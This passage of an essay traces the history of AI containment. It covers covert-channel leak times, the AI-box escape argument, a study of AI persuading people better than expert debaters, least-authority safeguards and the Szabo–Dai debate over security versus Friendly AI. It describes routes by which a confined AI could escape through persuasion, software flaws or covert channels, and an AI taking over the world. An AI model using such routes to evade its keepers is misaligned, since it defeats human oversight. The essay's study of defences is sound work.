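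Limiting the rate of leakage, his easier alternative, protects large secrets much better than small ones. The time a leak takes is the size of the secret in bits divided by the channel's capacity, which is the number of bits it can carry per second. The table gives this time for three secrets: a 256-bit encryption key, a file of 8 million bits (one megabyte, roughly the text of a long novel), and a program of 8 trillion bits (one terabyte).

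| Capacity | 256-bit key | 8 million bits | 8 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Under 3 seconds | About 22 hours | About 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | About 4 minutes | About 93 days | About 250,000 years |
| 1 bit every 100 seconds | About 7 hours | About 25 years | About 25 million years |

A limit of one bit per second would thus prevent a large AI from copying itself out through that channel, but it would hardly delay the theft of a key. Even a channel a hundred times slower would leak the key in less than a working day. A program can't leak a key it never had access to, so to protect small secrets the customer should limit the channel and also follow the other half of Lampson's advice, which is to limit what the program can access.

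In Lampson's setting, the untrusted program has an owner outside who is waiting for the data and knows how to read the signal. An AI in a laboratory might have no such accomplice, which would make it easier to confine. Without one, it would first have to create a receiver, perhaps by persuading someone to run a program. Even a perfect covert channel may therefore depend on the third premise.

### Persuasion in 2026

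Yudkowsky had to play the AI himself in 2002 because no machine could. By 2026 researchers could run the test with real systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

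The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. The systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the average for AI. In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to a canvasser.

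Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of this advantage to volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many false claims they had received, so a gatekeeper should not count on noticing a deception.

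This evidence strengthens the third premise. An AI can be more persuasive in text than nearly any human without being superintelligent, and in most box designs the gatekeeper and the AI communicate only through text.

Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. This effect falls well short of taking over a mind. About half of the opponents were still unconvinced, even though, unlike a gatekeeper, they had no duty to resist and nothing to lose by agreeing.

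The finding about volume also suggests a defence. Lampson limited the capacity of covert channels, but keepers could limit the permitted channel too, by making a boxed AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. This might work less well against an AI that persuades by means other than supplying information, which is the method the experimenters had instructed theirs to use. Human-level persuasion would still be a risk, since Yudkowsky won three games out of five while typing at human speed.

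Delay may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the policy experiments a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In Yudkowsky's protocol, a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think gets no benefit from it, because the AI player declares that the week has passed and carries on. A real week would give a gatekeeper time to cool off and talk to colleagues, though nobody has measured how much of the effect wears off within a week.

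### What a persuaded person can release

Least authority can't make people harder to persuade, but it can reduce what an AI gains by persuading them. For example, an AI may convince an engineer reading its report on a bridge that it deserves an internet connection. If she has no right to connect the machine, she would have to persuade a colleague who does, and he might need a second person's approval.

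This makes escape harder but does not rule it out, since a superintelligence might give her arguments to persuade each of her colleagues. The arrangement helps most if they never read the AI's own words and have to decide on separate evidence.

Yudkowsky saw that the number of gatekeepers might matter. He listed variants that others might try, including a committee whose members all have to agree, and a gatekeeper who could physically release the AI but has no right to. In another, committee members can act only in unison, and the AI can talk to each of them secretly. These variants would have tested least authority as applied to people. He said he had no time for anything so complicated. The first two of the five known games had a single gatekeeper, and no committee was reported for the last three.

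Hackenburg and colleagues also note that great persuasive skill doesn't give an AI unlimited reach outside the laboratory, because authentication and verification systems still control access to the platforms where it would contact people.

### Flaws and the finality of escape

The fourth premise is true of ordinary software, and the record of flaws in real systems was good reason to take it seriously. The damage a flaw can do depends on where it is. An AI that exploits a bug in the component that does the bridge arithmetic gains only what that component could reach, which is some numbers and a little processor time. If the bug is in the mechanism that keeps the components apart, the AI may gain access to everything. Least authority therefore limits the damage from many flaws that could otherwise be disastrous, and it reduces the number of parts that have to be correct. But an attacker who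 can find any flaw that exists could still escape through one in those remaining parts.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, which treats every failure as equivalent. In the box with one door, the AI is either in or out. In a system that grants access in many small pieces, the AI may obtain one file it should not have, or send one message to the wrong person, and the keepers may notice and withdraw the access before it gets further. A superintelligence might need only one file and a few seconds, which could leave them no time to respond, but a less able system might need several successes in a row, with a chance of detection at each.

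If escape required three separate successes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance on a given day, and the keepers repaired every partial breach overnight, the chance of escape would fall from one in a thousand to one in a billion per day, or about one in 270,000 over ten years. This assumes that the three barriers fail independently. Real failures are seldom that independent, and a single clever attacker makes them less so, because the same insight may defeat all three barriers. The calculation shows only how much the argument depends on the assumption that a single failure is final.

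### How able an AI the argument needs

All three writers made the argument about a mind far more capable than ours. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than his masters. Chalmers expected an initial period in which people could observe less advanced systems without giving them control. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the speaker who rejects boxes first concedes that sealed hardware "might work" for an AI less intelligent than a human.

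That concession covers every AI system that existed in 2002 and for many years afterwards. It would have mattered little to someone who expected a hard takeoff, because containment might then work for only a few days, which would hardly justify a research programme. Someone who expected decades of gradual improvement could accept all five premises about superintelligence and still want good access control for every system that came before it. The escape argument therefore explains the neglect of capability security only when combined with the belief that takeoff would be fast. Yudkowsky also had a separate reason not to work on containment, since he thought that an AI with good goals would not need a box.

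Finney's position fits this reading. In 2002 he agreed that a superintelligence should be able to change people's minds, and by the following year he had given Miller and colleagues detailed comments on their defence of capabilities. The two are compatible because the paper concerned software people already used. Finney is only one person, though, and neither text records what he thought about applying capabilities to AI.

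The argument also treats ability as a single quantity, so that an AI clever enough to persuade its keepers is clever enough for everything else. The systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested don't fit this assumption. They out-argued champion debaters but lost their whole advantage when they had to write short messages slowly. Keepers of such a system have to expect it to win an argument sometimes. The harm it can then do depends largely on what the person it has convinced can give it.

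## The choice of values over safeguards

A person can reject containment even if they think it can work. On this view, confining an AI with good goals mostly hinders it, while confining one with bad goals only delays the harm until its owners release it. Anyone who reasons this way will work on the AI's goals and regard access control as the wrong problem. Yudkowsky argued for this view at length in 2001, but it does not appear in a message he wrote about containment in 1998.

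### Atkins's question in 1998

Brian Atkins, who later co-founded the Singularity Institute with Yudkowsky, asked the Extropians list in December 1998 whether anyone had discussed the secure containment of an AI, perhaps a superintelligent one. Many people on the list seemed to think that it would break out whatever anyone did, and Atkins found this a little far-fetched. Yudkowsky (1998) gave him four reasons to take it seriously:

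- *Software has flaws.* Sun, the company behind the programming language Java, had once announced a flaw in it. Yudkowsky didn't remember whether an AI could have escaped through that flaw. But he regarded Java as a language designed purely for security, and even so it wasn't secure enough "to bet the planet on".
- *Keepers are open to manipulation.* A superintelligence that fully understood human persuasion could probably work people like puppets. It would need only one person to make an opening, which it could then widen by other means.
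- *Hardware is physical.* Codebreakers already had ways to attack hardened chips by using radiation to cause errors in their arithmetic. A superintelligence might find effects of this kind that nobody had thought of.
- *Containment is slow.* Running an AI in interpreted Java on simulated hardware might slow it a thousandfold, which would probably let less scrupulous groups have an AI ten years earlier.

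The ten-year delay in the last objection follows if computers double in speed every year, since a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. If they double every 18 months, the delay would be 15 years. Yudkowsky added that keeping the AI off computer networks would mean losing another factor of thousands or millions.

The first three objections are part of the escape argument. The fourth is close to Vinge's point about competition and applies even to a box that works. But the thousandfold slowdown comes from simulating hardware, which access control doesn't require. Giving a program fewer references doesn't slow it down. The ban on networks, however, is a real drawback of restricting access.

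Yudkowsky allowed that "no matter what you do" might be too strong and that there might be a 5 per cent chance of everything going right, but he asked whether anyone was desperate enough to take that chance. He wrote that nobody who respected higher intelligence should assume that people can predict or manipulate it. People couldn't even intervene in the economy with predictable results, he argued, and the lesson of the century was to leave the economy alone.

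If people cannot predict or manipulate a higher intelligence, they have little hope of choosing its goals, so Yudkowsky's remark counts against that approach as well as against containment. He was answering a question about whether containment could work, and he offered no alternative programme.

### The adversarial attitude

Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Singularity Institute published in June 2001, is a nearly book-length design for an AI whose goals would remain good for humanity while it improved itself. Drexler, who had earlier suggested confining advanced machines, contributed a commendation in which he credited the institute with starting to fill a large blank spot in the picture of humanity's future. He evidently saw no conflict between confining an AI and designing it to have good goals.

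Yudkowsky had argued for his pessimism about containment in 1998, but in 2001 he adopted it as a "conservative" assumption. By this he meant one that makes the designer's task harder, so that a design that succeeds under it will also succeed if the assumption proves too pessimistic. He held that a Friendly AI's good behaviour could not depend on the AI being stupid or misinformed, since that would fail as it grew more intelligent, and that it was safest to assume nobody could constrain it by force. This is a reasonable way to test a set of goals, but it doesn't justify omitting safeguards, just as an engineer who checks that a bridge would stand with one cable cut still installs the cable. Even so, a research programme that starts from this assumption will produce little work on restraint.

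He had also become more hopeful. He still thought people couldn't force a higher intelligence to do anything, but he now thought they might create one that wanted the right things.

In a section called "Beyond the Adversarial Attitude", Yudkowsky explains why he thought safeguards were the wrong place to start. He begins with old stories about wishes. In some, a djinn resents its orders and looks for a reading that will hurt the person who gave them. In others, a golem misunderstands its orders and digs a ditch ten miles long. He argues that people raised on such stories treat an AI like a human who might rebel, and so imagine layers of safeguards. He objects that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," and that those safeguards deal with events that would come long after the AI had begun to go wrong.

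Yudkowsky contrasted these stories with an ordinary decision to cross the street. Nobody making that decision worries about taking "cross" to mean "pave over", because the mind that forms the wish also carries it out and has the common sense that gives the wish meaning. He argued that programmers should therefore build into the AI whatever produces such wishes in themselves, instead of giving it orders. He called this aim "unity of will", and wanted unity with an idealised altruistic person more than with the AI's actual programmers.

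Yudkowsky also had a technical reason. He expected the AI to rewrite its own code, so a restriction that programmers had added from outside might not last. He wanted only features that the AI would restore if someone deleted them. This is a good objection to a restriction written into the AI itself, but a weaker one to a restriction that the operating system enforces. A program can rewrite itself completely and still hold only the references it was given, so to escape the restriction the AI would also have to gain control of the operating system.

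Yudkowsky then considers whether giving up the adversarial attitude leaves people defenceless. He argues that a Friendly AI should itself agree that safeguards are necessary, since radiation or a programming error might turn it into something it would now regard as unfriendly. He objects to thinking in terms of "controlling" the AI, but not to precautions against a fault that both people and the AI want to prevent. His design includes layered detection of mistakes and a hardware "flight recorder".

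Capability security is also useful without an adversary. Tymshare's compiler had no goals of its own, but Hardy's redesign would still have protected the billing file. A Friendly AI concerned about its own faults would have good reason to ask for least authority, just as a careful system administrator avoids doing routine work from an account with full rights.

The argument from timing, like the claim that one escape is final, holds only for an AI that can do irreparable harm at once. A weaker AI would take time to do damage after its goals changed, so limits on access can still prevent it, even if they help only once something has gone wrong.

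### Szabo and Dai in 2012

Eleven years later, *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (Dai, 2012) compared the two positions directly on LessWrong. It opened with a passage by Szabo, who considered AGI and its "goals" too vague to study and thought people could "only usefully ask computer security questions".

Szabo modeled his argument on cryptography. In symmetric-key encryption, two parties share a secret key, and nobody without it can read their messages in any practical amount of time. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all. Greater intelligence helps an attacker only if there is a shortcut. Szabo explicitly assumed there is none by assuming that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. He argued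 that if ordinary software could resist malicious programs as well as good encryption resists codebreakers, a program's intelligence and goals wouldn't matter.

Szabo knew researchers who thought this possible, and he linked to a 2004 report on Polaris, a system that Stiegler, Miller and others at Hewlett-Packard had built to run everyday Windows programs with least authority. He was in effect proposing capability security as the alternative to Friendly AI.

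Dai knew the security side well. He and Szabo had both studied computer science at the University of Washington and had similar ideas about digital money. Dai began Crypto++, a free library of encryption code that became one of the most popular, shortly after reading Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. One of his main motives was to make the world more secure against future beings like the Blight, the novel's hostile superintelligence. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists him on the Cypherpunks list, which discussed cryptography and privacy, from 1994 to 1996, on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and on LessWrong from 2009.

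By 2012 Dai no longer believed that security was the best way to a good Singularity, partly because it seemed to favour the attacker in every field except cryptography. He had had similar doubts since at least September 2002, when Lee Daniel Crocker quoted him on the Extropians list as wondering whether security was possible at all. He now suggested that Friendly AI was an "offensive" approach to the same problem, in which one's own AI takes over the world so that nobody has to defend against all the others.

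Dai's second reason was that security, in a general enough sense, requires an understanding of goals and is "essentially equivalent to solving Friendliness". He imagined living in an impregnable fortress. An unfriendly AI sends him a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely convincing, and he replaces his goals with the AI's. Nobody has breached the walls or taken his property, but it is unclear whether he has kept his property rights. The AI might do the same to one of his robot servants, which would go on believing that it served him. Dai could see no way to define "subverted" or "secure" for a person or an AI without referring to goals.

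Szabo replied briefly, in four points:

1. Computer security was one of the two most important things to study in connection with "this alleged threat".
2. The other was law, which millions of clever people had developed over more than a thousand years and tested every day on real agents with different values. No philosophy invented from scratch could compete with it.
3. He still considered "AGI" and "friendliness" anthropomorphic, infeasible or vague.
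4. Goals were worth studying only in actual algorithms or in mathematically defined classes of them. The nearest thing in software engineering was the postcondition, a statement that has to be true when a program finishes. One could imagine a world in which computers always checked postconditions, and other software ignored the output of any program that had violated one.

For instance, a postcondition for a sorting program might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order. A second program can check this without knowing how the sorting program works or what its programmers intended.

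The first point was a retreat because it made security one of two subjects instead of the only one. None of the four points dealt with the man in the fortress.

Other readers focused on law. One, a lawyer, objected that law depends on the individuals who enforce it, many of whom aren't careful about the issues that matter for AI, and that it has "backdoors" called legislators, who can make a court's rule irrelevant by passing a statute. Another noted that the financial industry often outmanoeuvres its regulators, and that restraining the weak is easier than restraining the strong. He thought civilian control of the armed forces was a closer comparison than contract law. He added that if laws were easy to enforce on AGI systems, the situation would be fairly manageable even if the systems had inhuman goals, but that there was no guarantee enforcement would be easy. This objection seems right.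 Law could supply rules for an AI, but someone would still need a means of enforcing them, such as access control.

The discussion then turned into a quarrel about how many lawyers had been highly intelligent. Szabo complained that people were reading him carelessly and said that he would stop posting in the thread. Dai asked whether he had been at fault too, and listed three questions that their discussions had left open. Szabo answered them in one more comment:

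| Dai's question | Szabo's answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that someone will create an AGI before specialised programs have filled all its economic niches? | The evidence can't distinguish the chance from an arbitrarily low one |
| How much hope is there of security against malware as strong as symmetric-key encryption? | A number would be false precision, but the goal is at least clear enough to gather evidence about |
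| Is the idea of an AI's "goals" really hopelessly vague? | That depends on how formally someone states the goal, and whether observations can measure progress towards it |

Dai replied that he had already read and enjoyed the essays Szabo recommended, but often couldn't see how Szabo reached his conclusions. He said he had wanted a response to his arguments, and that the questions were only meant to identify them. He got no further answer in the thread.

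Szabo and Dai disagreed about the threat as well as the remedy. A LessWrong thread from the same period, *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, quotes Szabo's warning against movements that ask people to worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences, and reports that he meant believers in the Singularity. Security was attractive to someone with that view because it is useful whether or not a superintelligence ever appears. Dai was asking what would provide enough protection if one did.

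### Whether security has to mention goals

Dai's second reason is correct about only some kinds of security. The rule "this program cannot write to files it was not handed", for example, holds if, in every possible run, the program's writes change only files it was handed. An auditor can apply this definition knowing only what files and writes are. The rule means the same thing whether the program has the goal of destroying the billing records or has no goals at all.

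Some rules about information can also be defined without referring to goals. A program keeps Alice's password from Bob if everything Bob can observe would be the same whatever the password was. Covert channels make this simple definition hard to satisfy.

"This person has not been subverted" is a different kind of statement. Suppose an engineer decides to close her bridge to traffic after reading an AI's report of a crack. The AI informed her if the crack is real, but subverted her if it invented the crack to get the bridge closed. The words, the channel and her action are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an auditor has to know whether the report was true and what she was trying to achieve. This is harder still with a philosophical argument, which nobody can check by inspecting a bridge.

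One reader of Dai's post suggested that this problem arises only for people who think their present values matter more than the ones they may hold later. Someone content with whatever they come to value could ask only for secure property and enforceable contracts. That position is consistent, but few people would be content with values that a hostile AI had given them.

The principle of least authority involves a goal of sorts, because it grants a program only the access its task requires, and somebody has to know the task. But the program rarely has to infer the task itself. When a user runs the "cat" command on two files, her choice of files determines what access the task requires. She chooses them based on her own goals, which the computer doesn't need to model.

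Even for subversion, "equivalent" is too strong. To notice that someone has turned a person against her own goals, a guard needs some way to recognise those goals. A Friendly AI would also have to pursue them competently, and keep doing so while it rewrote itself. A working guard would therefore leave much of the Friendly AI problem unsolved, although solving that problem would go a long way towards building the guard.

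Good goals would not make an AI secure either. Another reader objected that a Friendly AI stays friendly only until somebody breaks into it, and that it would be the most valuable target in the world. Dai answered that such an AI should be able to find and repair ordinary flaws in its own chips and network software, and that the remaining weaknesses would be hard to distinguish from failures of Friendliness. He therefore thought nobody should attempt a Friendly AI until its builders had improved themselves beyond human intelligence by safer means. Dai may be right about a finished superintelligence, but until it was finished, its builders would have to rely on ordinary computer security to keep intruders out.

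### An assistant that can send mail

Suppose an engineer lets an assistant program answer her mail about a bridge project. With ambient authority, the assistant can read everything she can and send mail to anyone. In a capability-based design, she gives it one reference to the messages about this project and another that delivers mail only to the contractor and the client. The assistant then can't send her drawings to a rival firm, even if it makes a mistake or a stranger tricks it, because it can't open the drawings or write to the firm.

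The assistant can still write anything to those two people. It could tell the contractor to use 12-millimetre bolts where the design requires 20. The correct message would go to the same address, with the same length and no attachment, so no limit on recipients can block one without blocking the other. The wrong message is harmful only because the engineer wants the bridge to stand. Because the contractor can also order steel and instruct a crew, the assistant's authority, in Miller and Shapiro's sense, extends far beyond the two people it can write to.

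| Rule for the assistant | What it prevents | What it leaves possible | Whose goals the rule mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write only to the contractor and the client | Mail to strangers | Any message to those two | Nobody's |
| Read only this project's messages | Leaks of drawings and other mail | Telling the client what the contractor said in confidence | Nobody's |
| Send only one of four fixed replies | Invented instructions | The wrong choice among the four | Nobody's |
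| Send only messages in which every bolt size matches the drawings | The wrong bolts | Any other false statement | Nobody's directly, though somebody chose what to check |
| Send only messages the engineer would endorse | Every harm she would object to | Mistakes about what she would endorse | The engineer's |

The fixed replies limit content as strictly as Yampolskiy's "safe questions" and make the assistant nearly useless. The check on bolt sizes is a postcondition of the kind Szabo recommended. A separate program could read the drawings and apply the check, so the assistant still wouldn't need to see them. Each such check turns a small part of what the engineer wants into something a program can test. Dai was right that goals eventually have to be specified, but the engineer can specify them one at a time. She can add checks for delivery dates or prices, though her list will never be complete.

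The engineer can also limit what a false message achieves. If the contractor changes the design only on an order signed with a key that the assistant doesn't hold, the false message about the bolts leads to a telephone call instead of a design change. This works for any harm that depends on a further step that can require a separate permission. It doesn't help when the words themselves do the damage, as when the assistant insults the client.

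The last rule in the table is Friendliness on a very small scale. The assistant has to know what one person wants for one bridge, and it can ask her when it is unsure. It might well follow the rule most of the time even if no one has solved the problem of human values.

### Useless or only insufficient

Dai had asked him why he didn't recommend working on security "while ignoring AGI, goals and Friendliness". His argument answers that question well, because the mail example shows that limits on access aren't enough for safety. But the example doesn't rule out that such limits could help someone who is also working on goals.

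The benefit of adding a safeguard is roughly the product of three quantities: the chance that the AI's goals are bad, the chance that the safeguard holds if they are, and the harm it then prevents. The safeguard is useless only if one of these is zero. Yudkowsky treats the second as zero when he remarks that the keepers have "already lost", but in his 1998 message he put it at perhaps 5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance is terrible as the planet's only protection. But if the work on goals has an even chance of failing, adding such a safeguard would prevent disaster in 2.5 per cent of all cases, which is a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. The safeguard should be much more likely to hold against an AI of modest ability.

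A comment in the 2012 thread made this case for boxing. The commenter agreed that a box was insufficient but thought it was a useful layer of defence that took little effort to add, especially for groups that didn't expect their program to become generally intelligent. The comment identified the terminal programs people would use to read a boxed AI's output as a neglected weak point, because they were written in languages prone to security flaws. It also proposed fake network connections with alarms that an AI would trigger if it tried to escape. Babcock and colleagues later justified light containment on similar grounds. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) extends the principle to safety work as a whole. It argues that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem and that safety needs "defense in depth", or many imperfect layers, both before and after an AI's release.

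One serious reply is that a safeguard may give its owners false confidence, so that they build or run an AI they would otherwise have left alone. That would raise the chance that an AI with bad goals exists, and the safeguard could do more harm than good. The other serious reply is that a safeguard that helps in a few cases out of a hundred may be worth having and still not be the best use of a researcher's year. The Singularity Institute was tiny in 2001, while universities and companies already paid many people to work on computer security, so it was defensible for the institute to put its own effort into goals.

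That defence justifies leaving others to invent access control, but it doesn't explain why AI risk writers made so little use of their methods, since borrowing a method takes much less time than developing one. Dai is the clearest known case of someone who moved from security to goals for stated reasons. He first lost confidence that anyone could make software secure, and the equivalence argument was his second reason.

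## Doubts that secure software could be built or adopted

In 2009, three years before his exchange with Szabo, Dai argued on LessWrong that trying to reduce the risk from AI by protecting the world's networks would cost a great deal and achieve little. He said companies and governments already had strong reasons to protect their networks and spent billions of dollars on it, but human attackers, some of them amateurs, still broke in often. Hundreds of millions of other computers had no protection, because their owners didn't know how to provide it or saw nothing on them worth protecting. He made an exception for cryptography, as he would again in 2012, but saw little hope that the rest of computer security would improve much within a few decades.

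Another reader asked what he thought of the object-capability model and of removing ambient authority. Dai answered that this was outside his speciality. He remembered reading about the model and Miller's language E years earlier and thinking they sounded like a good idea. He didn't know why so few people had adopted the model, but thought the reason might be inertia or drawbacks that its supporters seldom mentioned. He doubted that any security measure could reduce the risk of a bad Singularity by much unless society made huge sacrifices. He wrote that if the people working on such risks ever had enough money, one project should be to find out what approaches like this would require and achieve. With the resources they had, he gave that project a low priority.

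The replies were friendly to capabilities but not encouraging. One reader partly blamed inertia, and also thought that capability systems required users to understand more about what their programs were doing. Others reported that, among the researchers, Miller was at Google, several colleagues were at Hewlett-Packard, and another leading figure had just joined Microsoft. Another reader had hoped to use Coyotos, a capability-based operating system, but now thought it would probably never appear. Another knew of plenty of work on programming languages but no active operating system project that used the capability model.

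### Low adoption as evidence

Two accounts from 2010 support the observation that puzzled Dai. Neumann and Watson, who were then building a new capability system, wrote in *Capabilities Revisited* (2010) that capabilities had seen "relatively little use in general-purpose computing". Kissaki, a system administrator, complained in *Restricting the network* (2010) that promising capability projects, most recently Coyotos, had "fallen by the wayside".

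Low adoption can count against a method in two ways, and Dai's comment includes some of both. It may mean that people who tried the method found something wrong with it. It also makes the method harder for the next person to use, because they will find few tools and few engineers who know how to use them.

How strongly low adoption suggests a hidden fault in capabilities depends on how often sound methods fail to spread, which Dai would have needed to know. As an invented example, suppose someone starts with even odds that capabilities have a serious hidden fault, and expects a faulty method to stay marginal 95 per cent of the time. If a sound method would stay marginal only 20 per cent of the time, low adoption raises the chance of a hidden fault from 50 to 83 per cent. If a sound method would stay marginal 80 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 54 per cent. Someone who has seen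 many good ideas in computing fail to spread should therefore treat low adoption as very weak evidence of a fault.

Neumann and Watson's short history suggests that Dai was partly right on both counts. In the 1970s and 1980s, designers expected highly secure systems to build capabilities into the processor. Then chip makers moved to simpler processors and left complicated functions to the operating system. Security researchers turned to microkernels, very small operating system cores that let separately protected programs exchange messages. These ran on ordinary chips, but each message between protected programs took extra time, and splitting one program into many protected parts made it harder to write. Supporters of capabilities published these drawbacks, which concerned speed and convenience and gave no reason to think that the protection would fail.

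An argument among web engineers in December 2009 shows the inertia. When someone is logged in to her bank, her browser attaches a cookie proving it to every request it sends the bank, including requests triggered by pages on other sites. A malicious page can therefore make her browser send the bank an order she never gave. The browser is a confused deputy, just as Tymshare's compiler was. Stachowiak (2009), an engineer at Apple, described one school of thought that wanted to encourage capability mechanisms by refusing to extend the use of cookies to new web features, and another that wanted to build on the existing model, which "we are likely stuck with", and reduce its risks. Close (2009), who worked on capability security for the web, replied that the capability-style proposal would eliminate a whole class of attacks, and compared adopting it to replacing a programming language that allows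 memory errors with one that doesn't.

Stachowiak thought the dispute was mostly about design philosophy and didn't expect more debate to settle it. He said the case for the existing model was that everyone already used it. That is a good reason for a browser company to keep the model, but it isn't evidence of whether capabilities work.

### Why known techniques did not spread

The fullest account of this inertia appeared in 2017, when Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, tried to explain why the world was still so easy to attack. Miller had spent much of his career trying to get people to use capabilities, so he had some interest in an explanation that didn't fault the method. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

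1. *The techniques are old.* With a few exceptions, everything needed to build systems that largely resist attack has existed since the 1960s and 1970s, capabilities included. It would be enough if society could start computing again from the beginning.
2. *The installed base is too costly to rebuild.* Software and equipment worth trillions of dollars rest on foundations that nobody can secure, and replacing the foundations means replacing what stands on them.
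3. *Larger targets shelter small projects.* A new company is much more likely to fail for other reasons than because of an attack. It saves on training by following standard practice, and attackers go after someone bigger. By the time it is worth attacking, it can afford to manage its insecurity without curing it.
4. *The world is not "hostile enough".* States develop the most sophisticated attacks but have not seriously used them, so insecure products continue to succeed.
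5. *Small costs matter.* By the usual rule of thumb, a security mechanism that costs even 3 per cent more than the insecure alternative is very unlikely to spread.
6. *A disaster might not help.* After a major breach, frightened organisations would probably put still more effort into recognised best practice, because an emergency seems a bad time to experiment.

Like many people, Peterson and colleagues once hoped that governments and industry would rebuild once the danger became obvious. They gave up this hope after seeing the world's weak reaction to attacks that exposed massive vulnerabilities. They also complain that most abstract discussions of AGI ignore the difficulty of adoption, though Dai had made that difficulty central to his reply eight years earlier.

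They still saw hope in what they called a genetic takeover, in which a new system grows inside the old one, works alongside it, and replaces it only when enough people depend on the new one. Personal computers had displaced mainframes in this way. Earthquake codes take a similar approach when they require owners to reinforce old buildings as they renovate, instead of demolishing them all at once. Neumann and Watson had designed CHERI, a processor with built-in capabilities, on the same principle. It was meant to run existing operating systems with few changes, so that programmers could protect one component at a time. But when Peterson and colleagues listed CHERI, Capsicum and several similar projects in 2017, industry had not yet widely adopted any of them, and funding was low.

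Cryptocurrencies offer a rough test of the fourth step because they developed under constant attack. Peterson and colleagues regard them as an exception to their own pessimistic account, since victims of theft usually have nobody to compensate them and an insecure system should fail early and in public. Their main example is the DAO, a large early program on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that also runs its users' programs. Attackers exploited a known bug and took about $60 million, and Ethereum's community then changed the whole system to reverse the theft. Peterson and colleagues call this a terrible precedent. It is also a problem for their theory, because constant attack rewards careful design only if careless people have to bear their losses.

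Still, I see no strong reason to reject the argument as an account of ordinary business.

This argument gives an AI laboratory much less reason to do without capability security. It concerns getting the whole world to change, which matters to anyone who wants to protect everybody's computers from an AI that somebody else has released. Dai was discussing that problem in 2009. Peterson and colleagues address it too. They expect knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly even if the first AGI sits in an impenetrable box, and they expect some people to release their own.

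A laboratory that wants to restrict its own AI has a smaller task, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt secure software. It needs a limited number of secure machines, can do without most old software, and can pay 3 per cent more, or even 300 per cent more if it is worried enough. It would still face the shortage of tools and trained engineers, and the trouble with graphics processors that Babcock and colleagues described.

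### The published case against capabilities

Dai suspected that capability security might have faults its supporters kept quiet about. Critics had published several supposed faults, and Miller and colleagues wrote their 2003 paper to answer them. They report that people had cited two of these as reasons not to adopt capabilities: that capability systems can't confine a program, and that nobody can take back access once someone has it. A third belief, that access lists and capabilities are equivalent, discouraged adoption less directly by leaving no reason to switch.

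The claim about confinement goes back to a 1984 paper by W. E. Boebert. He considered a system with two levels of secrecy and two rules. A program may read only files at or below its own level, and may write only to files at or above it, so that secrets never flow downwards. Miller and colleagues retell his attack with Alice at the low level and Bob at the high level:

1. Alice holds a capability to write to the low file. She stores a copy of that capability in the low file itself.
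2. Bob has the right to read the low file, so he takes the capability out.
3. Bob reads a secret from the high file and uses his new capability to write it into the low one.

The attack works on the system Boebert described only because a program in that system can send a capability anywhere it can send data. Nearly all capability systems control the two separately. Bob can then have the right to read data from the low file without the right to take capabilities from it, which stops the attack at the second step. In 2000, two other researchers had formally proved that a system with such separate controls can enforce confinement, although their proof did not cover the covert channels discussed earlier.

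 One of the two was Shapiro, a co-author of the 2003 paper.

By then the mistake had spread. Paul Karger wrote in his 1988 thesis that capability systems had a "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", and eight pages later described how KeyKOS, a capability operating system, had solved it. An influential paper on security in Java repeated a version of the claim in 1997. The belief that capability systems could not take back access was just as old and also unfounded, since David Redell had described the forwarding method in 1974. Critics worried that long chains of forwarders would slow a system down, but KeyKOS and its successor EROS avoided most of the slowdown by storing where each chain led.

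Some experts held these beliefs too. With his permission, Miller and colleagues name the computer scientist David Wagner as someone who thought access lists and capabilities were roughly equal in power until one of the group convinced him otherwise. An AI risk writer who looked the subject up would have had little reason to doubt a view that even a security specialist had held. However, there is no sign that Dai believed any of the three myths, and Miller and colleagues don't show how many organisations turned capabilities down because of these myths. They show that the best-known theoretical objections were wrong, but only working systems could answer the practical ones.

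### Polaris

Hewlett-Packard tried to answer these doubts on ordinary office computers with Polaris, the system Szabo linked to in 2012. Polaris changed only how programs started, and left Windows and the programs themselves unmodified.

When a user double-clicked on a spreadsheet, Polaris started Excel in a separate account with almost no rights. It copied the spreadsheet to a folder that account could reach, and a small program kept the copy and the original in sync. If the user chose "Open" to load a second file, Polaris replaced Excel's file window with a Powerbox, the pattern Stiegler had worked on, so Excel gained access only to the file the user picked. A virus in the spreadsheet could damage the spreadsheet, but it couldn't search the disk for secrets or install itself to run the next day.

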